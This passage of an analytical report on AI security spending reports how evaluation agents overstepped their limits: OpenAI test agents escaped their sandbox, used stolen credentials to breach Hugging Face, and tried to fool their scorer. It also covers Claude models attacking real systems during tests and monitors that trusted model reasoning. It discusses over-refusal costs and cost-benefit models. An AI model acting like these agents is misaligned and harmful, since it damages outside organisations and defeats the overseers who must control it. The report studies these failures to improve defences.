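An average refusal rate does not show harms like this one. A filter that refuses 0.05 per cent of a million conversations refuses 500. If ten of the million are dangerous and the filter catches nearly all of them, about 98 per cent of the refusals fall on honest users. Most of those users lose little. But refusals cluster in certain kinds of work, and Hugging Face's investigators found the hosted models useless when they were needed most. Cunningham and colleagues noticed a mild version of the problem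 when the linear probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The problem is likely to be worse for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. AISI suggests that misuse may be easier to block without harming useful work when few legitimate requests resemble it. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to ask for help spreading a disease, but security staff handle attack code every day. A developer who extends a strict biological filter to cyber requests should therefore expect it to interfere with more legitimate work.

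Because GLM-5.2 was available, the refusals made Hugging Face's investigation slower and harder but did not stop it. Open models weaken the case for refusing criminals, who can download them, but they also limit the harm of refusing defenders. This applies only to defenders with the hardware and staff to run a large model, which a small company under attack may not have.

Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users by checking who is asking. According to SecureWorld, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme after the incident. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, complained in the same article that no leading provider offered a verified path for legitimate incident responders. Admitting a well-known company after a publicised breach doesn't fully address her complaint, because a little-known company would need approval within hours, or in advance.

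Verified access shows whether an account belongs to a known security team. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt found that any rule based on content alone lacks this kind of information. But the safeguard then depends on a login. If someone steals a verified investigator's password, the model will answer questions it would have refused from an unverified account.

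## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The intrusion that Hugging Face was investigating when hosted models refused to help began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into software. The models left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers in search of a way to pass. Nobody had jailbroken them or told them to attack Hugging Face. The incident is a hard case for any division between model and system, because the models did something they should not have done and ordinary weaknesses at both companies let them succeed.

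### From the test environment to Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must build a working attack on a program using one particular flaw. OpenAI ran the test on agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments without internet access, and switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the most the models could do. The agents could still fetch software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own network. OpenAI reports that agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet from 8 July.

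On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle uploaded datasets, by using exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

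Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The high failure rate mattered little because the agents replaced failed attempts so quickly. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted by Willison).

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote the fullest account of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised board inside the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained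 to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to generate the right answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers for full marks. This interpretation is uncertain because the researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of the 1,300 long transcripts.

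### Warnings from May onwards

The agents had escaped before the July incident. OpenAI's chronology shows two months of increasingly serious warning signs, and the company's staff noticed several of them at the time.

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in the package service during training, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
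| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights over the service and scanned the research network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw behind it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again by another path | OpenAI had resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |

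Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate the package service again, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, which is when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

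This delay probably did little further harm to Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out on 13 July. But the delay harmed OpenAI. On 19 July, agents found keys that earlier agents had left in the package service, took control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets.

### Which effort would have stopped it

Nobody could have patched the flaws in the package service in time, because nobody knew about them. When OpenAI blocked the flaw that agents had used in June, other agents found a different way out within two days of the service's return. On the system side, OpenAI could have searched for the flaws with its own models, which were evidently able to find them, or put a separate barrier between the package service and the internet. A more restrained model would also have prevented the escape, because it would not have used the flaws.

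The shared credential was a simpler mistake. Many research jobs used the same login to the package service. In May, the agents could use it to leave notes for one another without exploiting any flaw, and in June it gave them a starting point for taking administrator rights. OpenAI removed it from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, but agents soon found another way to leave messages.

By then, fixing the system may not have been enough, because the research model had been in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that training had in some cases rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, which probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them in July. A security flaw in May had helped shape the model's behaviour, and revoking a credential could not reverse that. The model's restraint and the sandbox were successive defences against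 the same harm, but they were not independent, because a leak in the sandbox had weakened the restraint.

OpenAI could not have removed the exposed tokens by putting effort into either its model or the systems around it. The tokens' owners could have revoked them, and Hugging Face could have searched its public datasets for them. A model that refused to use other people's credentials would have stopped this attack, but the tokens would still have been there for others to find. To Hugging Face, this was a conventional intrusion. It could fix the flaws in its data processing and limit what each worker could reach, but it had no influence over how the attacking model was trained.

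Weak escalation may have been the easiest of these failures to correct. OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, and staff correctly identified the test that had set off the alert. If they had stopped that test and kept similar ones paused until they understood the agents' messages, they would have lost some weeks of test results, but the July attack would probably not have happened. Someone had to recognise that agents collaborating against the rules were a security problem, but no new filter or firewall was necessary. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why the communication mattered.

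Of the intrusion's causes, model-level effort most directly addresses training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent gave itself full control of a machine to change the time on a social media post. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

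Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that supports this explanation. Researchers trained a model on 80 tasks in which cheating could earn a reward. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. The simulation made the break-in easy, so it measured willingness more than skill. The experiment can't establish how much of OpenAI's incident came from training, but it shows that rewarding shortcuts can produce a model that would do something similar.

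The test also made the agents more likely to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has solved, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing tasks that nobody can solve could have prevented much of this behaviour with little effort, and it involves neither model training nor server security.

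### A hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with OpenAI's production setup instead of the short, generic instructions it uses for research models. The production setup combines a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) with a harness (the software that lets the model act as an agent). OpenAI names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

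This is good evidence that the same weights can behave very differently in different settings. It also suggests that OpenAI's customers face much less of this risk than the July tests alone would imply. OpenAI calls such measures "system-level guardrails", but a system prompt that tells a model to stay within bounds is a model-level safeguard in the sense used here, and it is easy to add because it needs no retraining. The harness may also restrict what the model can reach. Since OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model behaving better and how much from it having fewer opportunities to misbehave.

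A 100-fold fall in propensity also does not mean a 100-fold fall in the chance of an incident. Suppose OpenAI runs 30,000 agents and 1 per cent of them would compromise outside infrastructure. Cutting that rate to 0.01 per cent reduces the expected number from 300 to 3, but if the agents act independently, the chance that at least one compromises outside infrastructure is still 95 per cent. However, three agents would probably achieve less than 300 agents would. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached several goals together that none could have reached alone.

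OpenAI also designed the test after learning what had gone wrong, and does not say how many times it ran it. The agents in July had already been told to use only the intended flaw. They discussed this instruction at length and tried to get around it. A better-worded prompt might work much better, but the test does not show that agents would follow it for days while hundreds of other agents suggested breaking it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how well safeguards worked, so OpenAI's work is the only evidence for the figure.

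OpenAI adds that its production classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in the test. That is reassuring about customer use, but classifiers are of little use for securing a test that has to produce such answers. OpenAI also found that "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. This finding is more relevant because such a reviewer could in principle allow an attack on the assigned target and block one on the package service.

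### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI divided its response into four parts, which cover both sides of the division.

| Part | Main measures | Class here |
|---|---|---|
| Research infrastructure | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work; separate network barriers around the sandbox and the cluster; regular attacks by OpenAI's own models to find weaknesses | System security |
| Monitoring | Automated review of models' reasoning and actions in training and tests, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes | Model-level |
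| Alignment | More safety training from the start; penalties for unsafe behaviour; set thresholds for intervening in a training run | Model-level |
| Incident response | Severity levels, named teams and clear authority to stop a run | Both |

The separate barriers follow from OpenAI's main security lesson, that overlapping controls must also be independent. In the intrusion, the barrier to the internet and the barriers between sandboxes both depended on the package service, which supplied software to the sandboxes, stood between them and the internet, and gave agents a shared place to leave messages. Agents that took over the service could defeat both kinds of barrier.

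Detection also has to be independent of prevention. The secrets agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported no use of these credentials to disable the monitoring, but it now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls themselves.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop them, but only if someone had acted on the alert, and in June nobody stopped the test. The monitoring is much more useful when combined with the new rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

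### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

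These models did not have to break out of their test environment, because a configuration error had left its internet connection open. Irregular, an outside security company, had built the environment, and Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. In the three incidents from the first review, the models got into real systems through basic security flaws such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

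In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On that view, the remedy was to improve the systems around the models, starting with a check of the connection before each run. By September Anthropic still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it now also blamed the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning about whether their targets were real.

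The evidence for this is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. Throughout the run, the model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's output had identified about 1 per cent as real.

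Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge this but continued as before. Only a direct statement that a machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. The false statement in the instructions therefore explains only part of what happened. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

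These replays also suggest that an instruction in a system prompt like OpenAI's could have much less effect later in a run that lasts many hours. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it read, but 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

Model-level effort might have helped here. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. It now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later simulation that tempted models to break the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models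 took such actions only when their reasoning correctly described the setting as fake.

On the system side, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, but that work had not covered outside tests. It now asks its partners to verify that the test environment is isolated, check that each task has a solution, and tell the model what it must not do instead of making claims about its surroundings. Isolation can't protect every test, because some need internet access. In August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

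Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents from the first review. Its classifiers against cyber misuse would have blocked all of them, but they react to the test instructions, so they would also have blocked the tests. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can therefore repeat the model's mistake, and a developer that wants independent controls should have at least one that judges the actions alone.

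## Where the next unit of spending should go

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their incidents by working on models, monitoring and infrastructure at the same time. An organisation with less money has to rank these measures by estimating what each would save, then buy the best one first.

### Seven rounds of $100,000

A hypothetical company offers its own model to the public and stores its customers' records. Theft of the records would cost it $10 million. Each year, thieves have a 20 per cent chance of stealing them through a conventional flaw and an independent 4 per cent chance of stealing them by manipulating the model. There is also a 1 per cent chance each year that the model gives an authorised user real help with a serious crime, which would cost $50 million if the company counts harm to other people as its own.

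Suppose each $100,000 spent on system security halves the chance of theft through a conventional flaw. Each $100,000 spent on the model halves both the chance of theft by manipulation and the chance of dangerous help. Before any of this spending, the chance of theft is

1 − (1 − 0.20)(1 − 0.04) = 23.2 per cent.

The company should therefore expect to lose $2.32 million a year to theft and $0.5 million to dangerous help, or $2.82 million in all. A first round of system security cuts the chance of theft to 13.6 per cent and saves $960,000. A first round of work on the model cuts the chance of theft only to 21.6 per cent, saving $160,000, but it also saves $250,000 on dangerous help, for a total of $410,000. The company should buy the first round of system security and then repeat the comparison with that security in place.

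| Round | Saving if spent on the system | Saving if spent on the model | Better purchase | Expected loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $960,000 | $410,000 | System | $1,860,000 |
| 2 | $480,000 | $430,000 | System | $1,380,000 |
| 3 | $240,000 | $440,000 | Model | $940,000 |
| 4 | $245,000 | $220,000 | System | $695,000 |
| 5 | $123,000 | $223,000 | Model | $473,000 |
| 6 | $124,000 | $111,000 | System | $349,000 |
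| 7 | $62,000 | $112,000 | Model | $237,000 |
| 8 | $62,000 | $56,000 | Neither | |

The first two rounds of spending go to the system, and later rounds alternate between the model and the system, starting with the model. The company should stop after the seventh round, because an eighth would cost $100,000 and save at most $62,000. By then it will have spent $400,000 on the system and $300,000 on the model.

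The saving from model work rises slightly over the first three rounds, even though the model stays the same, because fewer of the thefts that this work prevents would still happen by the other route.

System security comes first here because the conventional flaw starts out five times as likely to cause a theft. System work is no more effective than model work, since a round of either halves the risk it addresses. If dangerous help would cost $200 million instead of $50 million, the first round of model work would save $1.16 million and the model would come first. At $160 million, the first round of either would save the same amount.

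### When thieves change route

These savings depend on thieves giving up when they find the conventional flaw closed, but some will try to manipulate the model instead. If the first round of system security raised the chance of theft by manipulation from 4 to 8 per cent, the overall chance of theft would fall only to 17.2 per cent, and the saving would shrink from $960,000 to $600,000.

With this much displacement, the company should still buy system security first, but it should switch to the model after one round. Work on the model would then save $610,000, compared with $460,000 for more work on the system, even if no more thieves changed route. If the chance of theft by manipulation rose to just over 10 per cent, the model should come first, and if it rose to 14.7 per cent, the first round of system security would save nothing.

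Displacement can also run the other way. If thieves responded to a more resistant model by turning to the conventional flaw, and this raised its figure from 20 per cent to 22, the company would lose slightly more to theft than before. The only benefit left would be the reduction in dangerous help, for a net saving of $214,000.

The number of thieves who change route probably depends on their skills and on whether they want this company's records or any company's. The company can get some evidence of this by counting suspicious conversations before and after it closes a flaw.

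Thieves may also move to another company. The first company then keeps its full $960,000, but somebody else loses part of that amount. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) argues that companies therefore tend to spend too much on private defences, though it does not derive this formally from its model.

### Gordon and Loeb's 37 per cent

The best-known formal treatment of security budgets asks how much to spend in total. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm with one set of information to protect. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and L the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. Spending z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), so the firm's net benefit is

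[v − S(z, v)]·L − z.

The firm should spend until another dollar avoids only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves S, this point comes before spending reaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the original expected loss vL.

The halving rule used above shows where the number comes from. Halving at regular intervals means S = v·e^(−kz) for some rate k, so the best spending is z = ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, that is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. This share is largest at x = e, where it equals 1/e. If x is much larger, protection is so effective that a small budget removes almost all the loss. If x is below 1, protection works so poorly that the firm should buy none.

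The invented company's $700,000 is 25 per cent of its initial $2.82 million, well under the limit. The limit is most useful for checking ambitious plans. Anyone proposing to spend $2 million a year to protect this company would have to explain why the usual pattern of returns did not apply.

A firm can have good reasons to spend more than the limit. The result assumes that the firm already has some security in place, so that new measures have no fixed costs. It also excludes catastrophic losses, because a firm facing ruin would reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. The limit also depends on the shape of S. Ebel and Mitra's *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites later proofs that the limit holds whenever S is log-convex in spending, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining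 risk than the dollar before it.

Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* presents curves that break the limit. They describe threats that enough money can eliminate, so each dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk as that risk approaches zero. The best budget can approach 50 per cent of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, and 100 per cent if one technical condition is relaxed. For example, deleting an old administration page eliminates the threat it poses. If the page causes $100,000 of expected loss and deleting it costs $90,000, including the work of replacing what it did, the owner should delete it.

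Gordon and Loeb also show that the most vulnerable asset is not always the best one to protect. In their second family of curves, a certain amount of spending squares an attack's chance of success, which reduces a 50 per cent chance to 25 per cent but a 96 per cent chance only to 92 per cent. A model that gives way to almost every determined attacker may resemble the 96 per cent case. If so, a modest amount of robustness work would achieve little against those attackers, and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

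The more vulnerable of two data sets can warrant less spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, divides an invented manufacturer's data into 20 sets and allocates money in rounds of $1 million. It assumes that spending works best where the vulnerability is greatest, because the easy repairs have not yet been made. The first $1 million cuts an 80 per cent chance of a breach to 10 per cent. A data set worth $100 million then gets $3 million if its initial chance of a breach is 80 per cent but $4 million if it is 20 per cent, because the risk to the more vulnerable set falls so fast that further spending soon costs more than it saves.

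### Waiting for the first attack

These calculations apply to a company that knows where its risks are. In Böhme and Moore's iterated weakest link model, described earlier, the company lacks that knowledge and learns from each attack what to fix next.

Waiting for an attack before making repairs is sometimes cheaper than fixing everything in advance. Suppose attackers will exploit a flaw in one of ten components this year, the company doesn't know which one, and each component costs $100,000 to fix. Fixing all ten in advance costs $1 million. Waiting and fixing only the component that was attacked costs $100,000 plus the damage, so waiting is cheaper if the damage is below $900,000. If attackers then find a second flaw, the company pays for damage and repair twice, and waiting is cheaper only if each attack does less than $400,000 of damage.

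The company with $10 million of records at stake should not wait. A retailer facing small refund frauds probably should, since each fraud costs little and its staff can learn from each one how to block the trick. The same is true of many jailbreaks that produce merely offensive text, but not of jailbreaks that give real help with a weapon.

Waiting also requires the company to notice the attack. Dragos used planted secrets to detect attacks on three hosting companies that had not noticed them, so those companies would have learned nothing by waiting. A company that waits should put part of the savings into detection.

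### Finding flaws or repairing them faster

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* splits the budget differently, between discovery and repair. An attacker and a defender race to find the same weakness. The system is compromised only if the attacker finds it first, and it stays compromised until the defender repairs it. The defender can pay for a higher discovery rate m, which makes it more likely to win the race, or a higher repair rate μ, which shortens the compromise if it loses.

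The attacker compares the gain from a successful attack with the cost of searching, and gives up once

m × μ ≥ vr/c_A.

Here v is the attacker's gain per unit of time inside the system (not vulnerability, as in Gordon and Loeb), r is how quickly a unit of effort finds a weakness, and c_A is the cost of that unit. Doubling the repair rate deters an attacker as much as doubling the discovery rate, because an attacker gains little from a weakness that is repaired immediately.

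Deterring an attacker completely can cost more than it is worth. In the paper's numerical example, the discovery and repair rates both start at 1 and the threshold is 4, so an attack succeeds half the time. If another unit of discovery costs 2 or more and another unit of repair costs 6 or more, the defender should buy neither. If a unit of discovery costs at most 1, or a unit of repair at most 0.25, the defender should buy enough to deter the attacker completely. Between these prices, it should buy one or both and accept that some attacks will succeed.

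When the defender buys both discovery and repair without deterring the attacker, cheaper repair leads the defender to buy more repair and less discovery. The product of the two rates stays the same, and attacks succeed exactly as often as before, but each one is shorter. A company that judged its security by the number of successful attacks would see no benefit from the extra spending on repair, even though its losses had fallen.

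Each side of the budget splits this way, since a repair can be an updated filter or a revoked key. The company in the worked allocation could therefore have four places to put its next $100,000 instead of two.

Repair speed matters less when harm happens all at once. In the model, losses grow with the time an attacker spends inside, as they do when a hijacked assistant keeps issuing refunds or many people go on using a jailbreak. But when a thief could copy all the customer records in the first ten minutes, most of the money should go to discovery or to limits on what anyone can copy.

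### How much to connect

So far the company's use of AI has been fixed. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, lets a firm choose how widely to deploy AI as well as how much to spend on protecting it. The model uses five quantities:

- α is the scope of deployment, or how much of the firm's work uses the AI.
- d is spending on security, such as monitoring and incident response.
- θ is the AI's capability.
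- λ is how much damage a breach does, given how well the firm has contained it in advance.
- μ is how ready the firm is to get value from AI.

A breach happens with probability α/(α + d) and does damage λαθ. Damage grows with capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more access and more authority. Expected loss plus security spending is then λα²θ/(α + d) + d, and the cheapest level of spending is

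d* = α(√(λθ) − 1) when λθ is greater than 1,

and zero otherwise. The chance of a breach is then 1/√(λθ). Wider deployment doesn't change this chance, because the firm increases its security spending in proportion.

With μ set at 4, Choi's formulas give these results:

| Capability θ | Damage factor λ | Best deployment α | Security spending d* | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
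| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

In the first three rows, where containment is poor, a rise in capability from 1 to 4 makes the firm halve its deployment and still spend more on security. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. Deployment recovers only when capability is high enough for the extra productivity to outweigh the extra risk. In the last row, better containment reduces λ from 4 to 1, and the firm deploys five times as much AI of the same capability. Its expected losses from breaches rise from 4 to 10 because it uses so much more AI, but its profit rises too.

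Choi treats containment separately from yearly security spending because firms build it up slowly. Dividing data into separate stores and giving each program only the access it needs can take years, while a firm can hire a monitoring service next month. A firm that has neglected containment may therefore do best to deploy less for now.

The paradox depends on the assumption that more capable systems get more authority. It disappears if a firm can use a better model without giving it more access. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed, but acknowledges that such surveys don't show privileges rising with capability. Choi's model also has no separate term for the AI model's robustness, so it can't show whether d should go to the AI model or the system around it.

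It does suggest another purchase for the company in the worked allocation. Engineers could limit the model to a tenth of the customer records, so that theft by manipulation would cost $1 million instead of $10 million. Doing this first would save $288,000 a year. If the change cost $100,000, it would return less per dollar than a round of spending on either the model or the system. If it cost $30,000, it would return as much per dollar as the first round of system security.

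### What AI does to the cost of finding flaws

AI is making software flaws easier to find and exploit, which can make last year's estimates wrong. The programming language PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, which stayed in the code because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security research group Calif used AI to build working attacks from them. The two resulting vulnerabilities, together called PHP2Shell, had been in PHP for more than a decade.

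PHP's maintainers released emergency updates on 21 October, and mass patching followed worldwide (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*). OpenAI said that leading AI models had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). AI also helped defenders test the fixes, but it may now make unpatched servers easier to attack (Popular AI, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

The code did not change between 2024 and 2026, but exploiting it came to take less effort. A company that put the chance of an attack through these bugs near zero in 2024 had good reason to, but that estimate was wrong two years later. Most companies have a list of known weaknesses they judged too hard to exploit, and they should probably recheck those judgements whenever a much stronger model comes out.

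AI made the PHP flaws cheaper to find, but every website's operator still had to install the update, and many took their sites offline in the meantime. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes a community that found the flaws but had trouble with the last step. Bono gives a general reason to expect this. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to fix it without breaking anything else, on systems that must keep running. As discovery gets cheaper for everyone, more of the budget should go to installing repairs quickly.

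The numerical examples in *Defensive Sufficiency* support this. When searching for weaknesses costs the attacker an eighth of the standard amount, the defender should put all its extra money into faster repair. Its total cost, including expected losses, is then 4.10 units, compared with 6.57 if it can pay only for more discovery. These figures are illustrative and were not fitted to real attacks.

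Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. Mass hacking didn't follow, but the shutdowns and patches may have prevented it. For the company with $10 million of records, a day offline that cost $50,000 in lost business would be worthwhile if it avoided even a 0.5 per cent chance of theft.

Attackers can also use AI against the defences themselves. In Bono's model, the chance of a breach is

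q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)],

where q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, h is how much AI strengthens attacks, d is the amount of defensive AI, δ is how effective each unit of it is, and s is a scaling factor. Take the worked allocation's 20 per cent as q₀. If AI doubles the strength of attacks and the company does nothing, the chance rises to 33 per cent. Defensive AI with δds equal to 3 brings it down to 11 per cent. But attackers study the defences they meet, and if they halve δ, the chance goes back up to 17 per cent.

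Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. It is probably larger for measures that recognise attacks, such as classifiers and intrusion alarms, than for measures that remove a weakness, because attackers can't adapt their methods to exploit a page that has been deleted. If so, that is a reason to choose patches and deletions over filters wherever both are available. When the risk is that a model gives dangerous help to authorised users, there is often nothing to delete, and the company has to keep paying to update its filters.

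The discount also depends on whether the company's defences share information. In Bono's model, attackers gain nothing from having many routes if evidence of an attack on one fully informs detection on all the others. A company could get some of this benefit by sending alerts about unusual database activity to the people who read suspicious conversations, and reports of suspicious conversations to the people who monitor the databases.

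Cheaper flaw-finding can shift spending toward the system or toward the model. If AI helps only attackers and the chance of theft through a conventional flaw rises from 20 to 33 per cent, the first round of system security saves $1.6 million instead of $960,000. If AI instead helps the company so much that $100,000 removes 90 per cent of this risk rather than half, then starting from 20 per cent, the first round saves $1.73 million. A second round saves only $173,000, compared with $446,000 for work on the model, so the company should still start with the system but switch to the model after one round.

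This second case assumes that AI removes old flaws faster than new ones appear. AI is also getting better at attacking models. AISI's automated search for jailbreaks could make manipulation and dangerous help more likely, and the switch to model work would then come even sooner.

### How wrong the estimates may be

A company can usually get a good estimate of a measure's cost by asking for a quote. It can estimate the damage from data theft by counting records and asking lawyers and insurers. Scans and test break-ins give some idea of how likely a conventional flaw is. For manipulation, testers can measure how often an attack succeeds, but the company also has to guess how many people will try and how skilled they are. Dangerous help is the hardest to estimate because severe cases are rare and published incidents leave out much of the misuse.

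Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to estimate the chance of an attack or of its success, and that very large losses are especially hard to value. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a similar difficulty in estimating how much each extra million spent will reduce the risk.

A ranking can be right even when the estimates behind it are far off. The next table shows how wrong each estimate in the worked allocation would have to be, if the others were correct, before the first $100,000 should go to the model instead of the system.

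| Input | Estimate | The model should come first if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of theft through a conventional flaw | 20% | below 9% |
| Yearly chance of theft by manipulating the model | 4% | above 15% |
| Cost of data theft | $10 million | below $3.1 million |
| Yearly chance of dangerous help | 1% | above 3.2% |
| Cost of dangerous help | $50 million | above $160 million |
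| Conventional risk removed by $100,000 | 50% | below 21% |
| Model risks removed by $100,000 | 50% | never |

The last row's entry is "never" because even a perfect model, with no chance of manipulation or dangerous help, would save only $820,000, less than the $960,000 saved by halving the conventional risk. The company can therefore know where to start even if it is quite unsure how well its model work performs.

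But several smaller errors in the same direction can reverse the ranking. If the conventional risk and the cost of theft are 25% lower than the company estimated, and the other three probabilities and costs are 25% higher, the first round would save $534,000 if spent on the system and $550,000 if spent on the model. Such errors could easily occur together, for example if a security team that knows servers well made all the estimates.

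The cost of dangerous help needs particular care to estimate because it could be far higher than the most likely figure. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that an incident would cost $50 million and a 10 per cent chance that it would cost $2 billion. The average is $245 million, which puts the model first by a wide margin. A company that used only the most likely cost would get the order wrong, even though its best guess was reasonable.

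The choice in the second round is much closer than in the first. The ranking reverses if the remaining conventional risk is below 9 per cent instead of the estimated 10, and no company can estimate a yearly probability that precisely. But a mistake costs only $50,000 a year, and less if the company soon buys a third round, because on the original estimates it will then have bought two rounds of system security and one of model work, whichever it chose second.

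## Suppliers, free riding and liability

The company in the worked allocation controlled both its model and its servers. Most AI products also depend on free software, rented models, hosting companies and contractors, and each supplier sets its own security budget. A party that bears only part of the loss from a failure has reason to spend less than would be best for everyone.

### A developer and its supplier

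Suppose a developer loses $100,000 if a shared system fails, and its supplier loses $20,000. A unit of effort costs either of them $1,000, and the chance that the system holds is again P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). In Varian's model, each party i chooses its own effort xᵢ to maximise

vᵢ·P(F) − cᵢ·xᵢ,

where vᵢ is its own stake and cᵢ its own unit cost. It ignores the other party's stake.

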